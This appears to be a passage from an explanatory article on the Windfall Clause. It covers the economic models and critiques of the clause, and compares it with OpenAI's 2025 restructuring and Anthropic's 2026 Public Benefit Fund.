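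Bova and colleagues first considered an early Clause, which firms decide whether to join before they know their capabilities. In their standard case there are two firms, μ is 2 and *e* is 0.5. Without a pledge, each firm can expect a payoff of about 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, neither cares who wins, so both choose full safety and each receives 1 − *d*. Firms therefore do better by joining if *d* is no higher than about 0.4.

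Firms have more reason to join when more competitors, closer capabilities or greater enmity make the race more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the same formula raises the limit on *d* to about 0.67. Firms would then join even if they would rather let a rival keep the money than give it to the chosen causes, because the race without a pledge is so likely to end in disaster. The authors warned policymakers not to make the race more dangerous in order to encourage signing.

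Bova and colleagues then considered a late Clause, which firms choose once they know each other's capabilities. If the chance of avoiding disaster without a pledge, *s*, is below 1, some pledge benefits every firm as long as *d* is at most 1/(1 + *s*), which is always more than 0.5. The firms also need to pledge less. In the illustration above, about 65% of the prize is enough for full safety. They concluded that firms which had signed early would rarely want to leave as they learned more.

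That conclusion is too strong for a firm that is far ahead. Such a firm is the most likely to owe the money, but again has the least reason to promise it. A leader whose advantage is at least *e* would choose full safety anyway, so the pledge costs it money and gives it nothing in return. In the standard case, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the leader is that far ahead in 56% of races.

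The model also assumes that the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Firms therefore need not fear losing investors to competitors outside the agreement, but any single firm can block the pledge. When a commenter on *FHI Report* suggested that firms sign on condition that others did, the post's author expected antitrust problems. The model's other important assumptions are that there is one winner, that a disaster hurts all firms equally, that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that the winner pays. If these hold, it does not matter how remote the windfall is, because the pledge's costs and benefits both arise only if the race happens.

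### Who decides where the money goes

Bova and colleagues assumed that the winner and the losers would view the donations in the same way. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum essay circulating by March 2023, argues that the two sides would view the donations very differently because the winner's managers would influence how the money is spent.

A chief executive can normally spend little of a company's profit as they choose. A founder might own 10% of the shares and a hired manager much less, while the rest belongs to pension funds, index funds and other investors. The Clause would take perhaps half the profit from all these owners and, according to the essay, effectively let management direct it. Management could not spend the money on itself, but a vast charitable account is almost as useful as personal wealth to somebody with political ambitions. Rival executives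 would earn less from their own investments in the winning company, while it spent trillions on causes they might detest.

Ben West illustrated the argument with numbers in the comments. Without the Clause, a founder might control 10% of profits. With it, the same founder would control 5% personally and another 50% for charity. If founders prefer the second arrangement, the pledge gives them more reason to race.

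The illustration above shows how this could reverse Bova and colleagues' result. If the lead, the enmity and the half-prize pledge stay the same, but the winner values the donations as much as its own money (*d* = 0) and the loser strongly dislikes them (*d* = 0.7), the winner still receives 1 while the loser's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The chance of avoiding disaster then falls from 40% to 33%.

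Another commenter objected that every distributor sketched in the 2020 report is outside the developer's control. The essay's author replied that the criticism was aimed at the Clause as firms were likely to implement it. The author knew of no firm that had signed such a pledge and set up a binding trust, and expected management to have great discretion over how a trust was designed. When asked about board supervision, the author thought it would prevent gross abuse but leave most choices to management, especially where founders hold extra votes.

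The critique does not defeat a pledge with an independent distributor and fixed beneficiaries. The essay recommends naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every firm, and suggests equal cash payments to all people as one option. But O'Keefe and colleagues were willing to give firms some influence over spending in return for their support, and American courts might not limit that influence. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, which they cited to show that large gifts are lawful, the company's donation built a museum for its chief executive's art collection.

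### Taxes, competition law and public ownership

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes have more democratic legitimacy and that states may be better at making firms pay. But they did not think a binding tax with proceeds shared worldwide was politically feasible, whereas a voluntary pledge needs only a few companies to agree. A firm that had already earned a windfall could also use its enormous resources to lobby against new taxes.

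National taxes mostly benefit the country that collects them. Foreign aid made up 1.2% of the American budget in 2016, although money goes much further in poor countries. "The Windfall Clause" cited an estimate that American health experts consider $50,000 good value for an extra year of healthy life, and that charities can provide one abroad for as little as $100.

A pledge and a tax together might also exceed 100% of profit, according to the CEO essay, because the brackets count profits before tax and American law limits the deduction for gifts. For instance, a 60% tax and a 50% pledge would take $1.10 of each additional dollar of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a well-designed global tax should replace the pledge, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify.

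Larks noticed that the report says the Clause is not meant to replace taxes, yet offers a lower risk of taxation as a reason to sign. The post's author replied that the Clause could not legally stop a tax but would make one less likely. If so, the public might otherwise have collected some of the pledged money as tax.

Competition law might not prevent the windfall. American law forbids anticompetitive conduct in gaining or keeping a monopoly, but not monopoly itself, and a firm might come to dominate AI without such conduct. A universal basic income is compatible with the Clause, which could raise money to fund it.

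The Windfall Clause does not give the public a say in how firms use the technology. Anthony Aguirre proposed a Sovereign Automation Fund, similar to the public wealth funds later proposed in 2026. It would buy shares in AI companies and give people dividends and votes that they could not sell. Firms would get used to the arrangement from the start, instead of facing a large obligation only once they were rich. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that buying meaningful stakes would be extremely expensive and that directors could resist with a "poison pill", a takeover defence that commonly blocks purchases of as little as 10% to 15% of a company.

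### Sharing ownership before the windfall

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning think the Clause acts too late. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic control of new technology, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the Clause originated. In the Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they objected that the pledge takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily powerful. They argued that this company might overturn or ignore the commitment, and that the payments would not change the forces that keep producing inequality.

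They also mistakenly wrote that a company earning 10% of world output would give away only about 1.81% of its profits. The payment would be 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the company's profits. The corrected figure weakens their claim that the sums would be trivial, but not their objection about power.

They doubted that governments would let a company grow so large. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at under 2% of American GDP, and Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company. These examples also count against the fear that nobody could make a windfall firm pay, since a government able to break up a company can probably tax it too.

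In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning called for "predistribution", which means spreading skills and income-producing assets before wealth concentrates. They drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured a "property-owning democracy" over a welfare state that leaves ownership in few hands. Their main historical example was the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

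Huang and Manning also argued that governments listen to citizens partly because they need the taxes that working people pay. If AI produces most of the wealth and people live on payments from the state, they lose that leverage and may be too weak to defend the payments. A basic income could help if it arrived early enough for people to invest in skills and technology, but Huang and Manning feared that governments would not act until labour markets had collapsed.

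They proposed training in the use of AI, investment in electricity and internet access, and lower prices for AI services in poorer regions. Governments could treat computing power as a public utility and guarantee everyone an allocation. A national fund could hold shares in AI companies, which the companies would perhaps contribute in return for the publicly funded research they used. A trucking company seeking approval for driverless vehicles might hand over equity, some of which would go to the drivers it replaced.

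A defender of the Clause can answer that most of these measures need governments to spend money or confront companies now, while the pledge costs little until there is a windfall. Training also loses much of its economic value if AI eventually does nearly all work better than people, which is one of the situations the Clause was meant for. Huang and Manning reply that people could still own part of the AI. They also accept that redistribution may be necessary, so a government could pursue their programme while companies signed the pledge.

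In one version of the Clause, a firm places low-ranking shares in trust when it signs, which comes closer to predistribution. But those shares would have no votes and little value until the company was enormously rich, so they would not give people the skills or bargaining power that Huang and Manning want them to have by then.

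## What companies and governments did instead (2019 to December 2026)

As of December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead set aside large blocks of shares for public purposes. Each company wrote its own terms, and neither gave an independent distributor control of the money.

### What the 2020 brackets would collect today

Signing the clause would have cost the largest companies very little so far. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a firm with $200 billion in pre-tax profits would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $80 billion, which is $0.8 billion, or 0.4% of its profits. The 20% rate would apply only to profits above $1.2 trillion.

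Several technology companies have made annual profits above 0.1% of GWP since 2018. Apple reported $132.7 billion before tax for its 2025 financial year and Microsoft $123.6 billion, so at a GWP of $120 trillion they would owe about $127 million and $36 million. Alphabet earned about $132 billion after tax in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, so their pre-tax profits were also above 0.1% of GWP. The AI company Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and would owe nothing.

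### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI adopted something close to the Clause before the 2020 report came out. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap negotiated in advance, and the nonprofit would own any returns beyond it (OpenAI 2019). The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected success to bring in "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and staff, in which case most of a windfall would have gone to the nonprofit.

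Like the Clause, OpenAI's profit cap was a promise made early and written into contracts. But the cap depended on each investor's return rather than the size of the world economy, and later investors negotiated their own limits. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", which would have left more for the nonprofit. In 2019, OpenAI had also reserved some freedom to change its approach, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

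OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to the company's *Our structure*, every shareholder now owns the same ordinary stock. *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that investors' returns were no longer capped. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

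The exchange gave the nonprofit more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extraordinarily well. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the caps had totalled $1 trillion and that investors and staff were paid first. If the company paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it $130 billion. If the company paid out $5 trillion, the kind of outcome the Windfall Clause was written for, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, but its stake would bring it $1.3 trillion. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, emphasised the moderate case, writing that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can.)

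Critics thought the nonprofit had received too little in OpenAI's restructuring. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objected that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, and OpenAI's answer that the Foundation also holds a warrant.

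A warrant is a contractual right to obtain shares later at a set price. This one gives the Foundation more equity if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price above that level. The 26% stake implies that OpenAI was worth $500 billion in 2025, so the extra equity would begin at a valuation of about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. The price is measured at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation would receive nothing extra if the price passed that level but fell back below it before 2040. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* noted that OpenAI called the additional equity "significant" but gave no amount.

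The Foundation's 26% stake is still large by the standard of the 2020 proposal. Under the proposal's illustrative brackets, a firm would owe 26% of its profits only if it earned more than about 13% of gross world product. This comparison somewhat overstates the stake, because shareholders can claim only what is left after tax and OpenAI can dilute the Foundation's stake by issuing new shares.

The Foundation is also much less independent than the distributor O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them, but at the time of the restructuring all but one of the Foundation's own directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised to move a second director off the company's board within a year. If the Foundation needed to enforce its warrant against the company, most of the people deciding whether to sue would also be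 on the company's board.

OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Taylor wrote that the company made several changes as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues had doubted that attorneys general had much incentive to police charitable funds. This case suggests that they will act when the charity is big enough, though their involvement did not save the cap.

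The Foundation has first committed $25 billion to health and protection against the risks of AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the stake's value at the restructuring.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it first sold shares to the public, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. Anthropic compared this to the escalating share awards that technology companies often give their executives, and said it was directing that equity to the public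 instead.

Anthropic's filings for the share sale answered some of the open questions. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) noted that the registration statement of 26 October described the 5% as already contributed and did not mention a stockholder vote. The baseline is the public offering price, which was $83 a share in the sale that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70.3 billion. Under the 2020 brackets, a firm in a $120 trillion economy would need pre-tax profits of about $1.5 trillion to owe that much in a single year.

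The October announcement left it unclear how quickly the 2% steps would accumulate. Suppose the share price rises tenfold, to $830.

- If each step required a further rise of half the baseline, or $41.50, the price would pass 18 steps. The fund could receive 36% on top of its original 5%, for a total of 41%.
- If each step required a 50% rise from the previous one, the steps would fall at about $125, $187, $280, $420 and $630. The sixth would be at $945, so the fund could receive 10% on top of its 5%, for a total of 15%.

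The registration statement made clear that the steps compound, so 15% is the right figure, though a slight overestimate. Each contribution consists of new shares, which increase the total, so after five full steps the fund would own about 14% of the company if it had sold nothing and Anthropic had issued no other shares.

The final prospectus requires the shares to close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and to average above it over the last ten days, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026). A brief jump in the price is therefore not enough. Even if the shares pass this test, the board decides each time whether to contribute anything. According to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, well short of the first milestone.

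Anthropic shows why O'Keefe had begun to favour a trigger based on market value. Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion while it was still making an operating loss, so a pledge tied to profits would have produced nothing. Anthropic contributes shares, so it does not risk owing cash it does not have.

Control of the fund is a bigger departure from the 2020 design. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. For accounting purposes, Anthropic does not count the fund's shares as outstanding while the fund holds them. The public gets nothing until the fund gives shares away or sells them and spends the proceeds, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for that.

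For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out. Once the board approves a governance structure, four managers will take over: chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, their fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as independent, with trustees who have no financial interest in the company. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other three.

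The board that must approve each new contribution therefore has a majority that the founders did not elect. But three of the fund's first four managers are founders. The 2023 essay on chief executives and race dynamics warned about a similar arrangement, in which the winning company's leaders direct a huge charitable account. Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but it spends other money on politics, including $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

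Anthropic said it chose this legal form instead of a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large grants to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, for example workers who lose out to AI. EconoTimes relayed an Associated Press report that companies of this type have to disclose less than charitable foundations do, and that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess.

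Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting both the fund and gifts from its founders and employees. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, which would be worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half the staff have also pledged shares, which the company matches at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Anthropic recorded $2.1 billion in matching costs in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses.

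| | Windfall Clause, 2020 draft | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 1% of profits above 0.1% of GWP | 26% of shares in 2025 | 5% of shares in 2026 |
| What triggers more | Higher profits as a share of GWP | Share price up more than tenfold after 15 years | Each further 50% rise in the share price |
| Must the company pay more? | Yes, by contract | Yes, under the warrant | No, the board chooses |
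| Who receives it | An independent distributor | The nonprofit that controls the company | A subsidiary of the company |
| Who could sue for payment | The distributor | The Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the company | No outside party that Anthropic has announced |

### Why no company signed

No AI company appears to have published its reasons for not signing the Clause. The best documentary evidence is OpenAI's explanation that dropping its cap on returns would help it raise capital and attract and retain talent. O'Keefe and colleagues had feared that signing the Clause would make both harder. The cap did not make fundraising impossible, since OpenAI raised billions of dollars during the six years it was in place, but the company evidently came to see it as a disadvantage.

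The expected cost of signing probably does not explain much about why Anthropic has not signed, since it has put shares worth about $70 billion into its fund and would have owed nothing under the 2020 brackets. The company seems more reluctant to give up control over when the money goes out and who gets it than to give up the money itself. This inference is uncertain because Anthropic still owns the fund, and it could not have kept the money if it had made a binding promise to an outsider.

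Timing may also matter, because the legal case for signing early is harder to make at a company that investors value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus that its public-benefit decisions may raise costs and lower earnings per share. An open-ended contract to give away up to half of future profits would have required a much more serious warning to new investors.

### Public funds

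Some proposals would give the public a stake in AI companies whether or not the companies volunteer one. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50% public stake, and the Trump administration has shown interest in a public fund. Both ideas are closer to Anthony Aguirre's Sovereign Automation Fund than to the Clause, because the public would share in ownership before any company earned a windfall.

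OpenAI made a milder proposal in an April 2026 policy paper. According to EconoTimes, a Public Wealth Fund would invest in diversified, long-term assets that gain from AI, including AI developers and businesses that adopt their technology. It could distribute the returns to citizens, including those with no investments of their own. OpenAI left open who would pay for the fund, so it did not commit to contributing anything.

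A national fund has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a national tax. A government could compel companies to contribute, but a fund that pays a country's citizens does nothing for people elsewhere.

### What became of the authors

The institutions behind the proposal are no longer part of Oxford. The Centre for the Governance of AI left to become an independent nonprofit in 2021, and the university closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. Among the co-authors, Allan Dafoe went to Google DeepMind, Jade Leung went to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Ben Garfinkel became director of the Centre.

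A nonprofit called the Windfall Trust studies policies for sharing the gains from AI and has published a catalogue of them, the *Windfall Policy Atlas*. The 2020 report had used the same name for one of its three possible distributors, but the nonprofit is a separate organisation. No AI company has signed a Clause that would send the nonprofit money.

O'Keefe left OpenAI and became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), he proposed that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI together and share its benefits with other countries. This would make governments, rather than companies as in the Clause, responsible for sharing the benefits. Neither he nor his co-authors on the Windfall Clause appear to have published a full retrospective on it. The closest is O'Keefe's 2022 reply to Jan Leike, in which he still suggested ways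 to make the contract easier to enforce.
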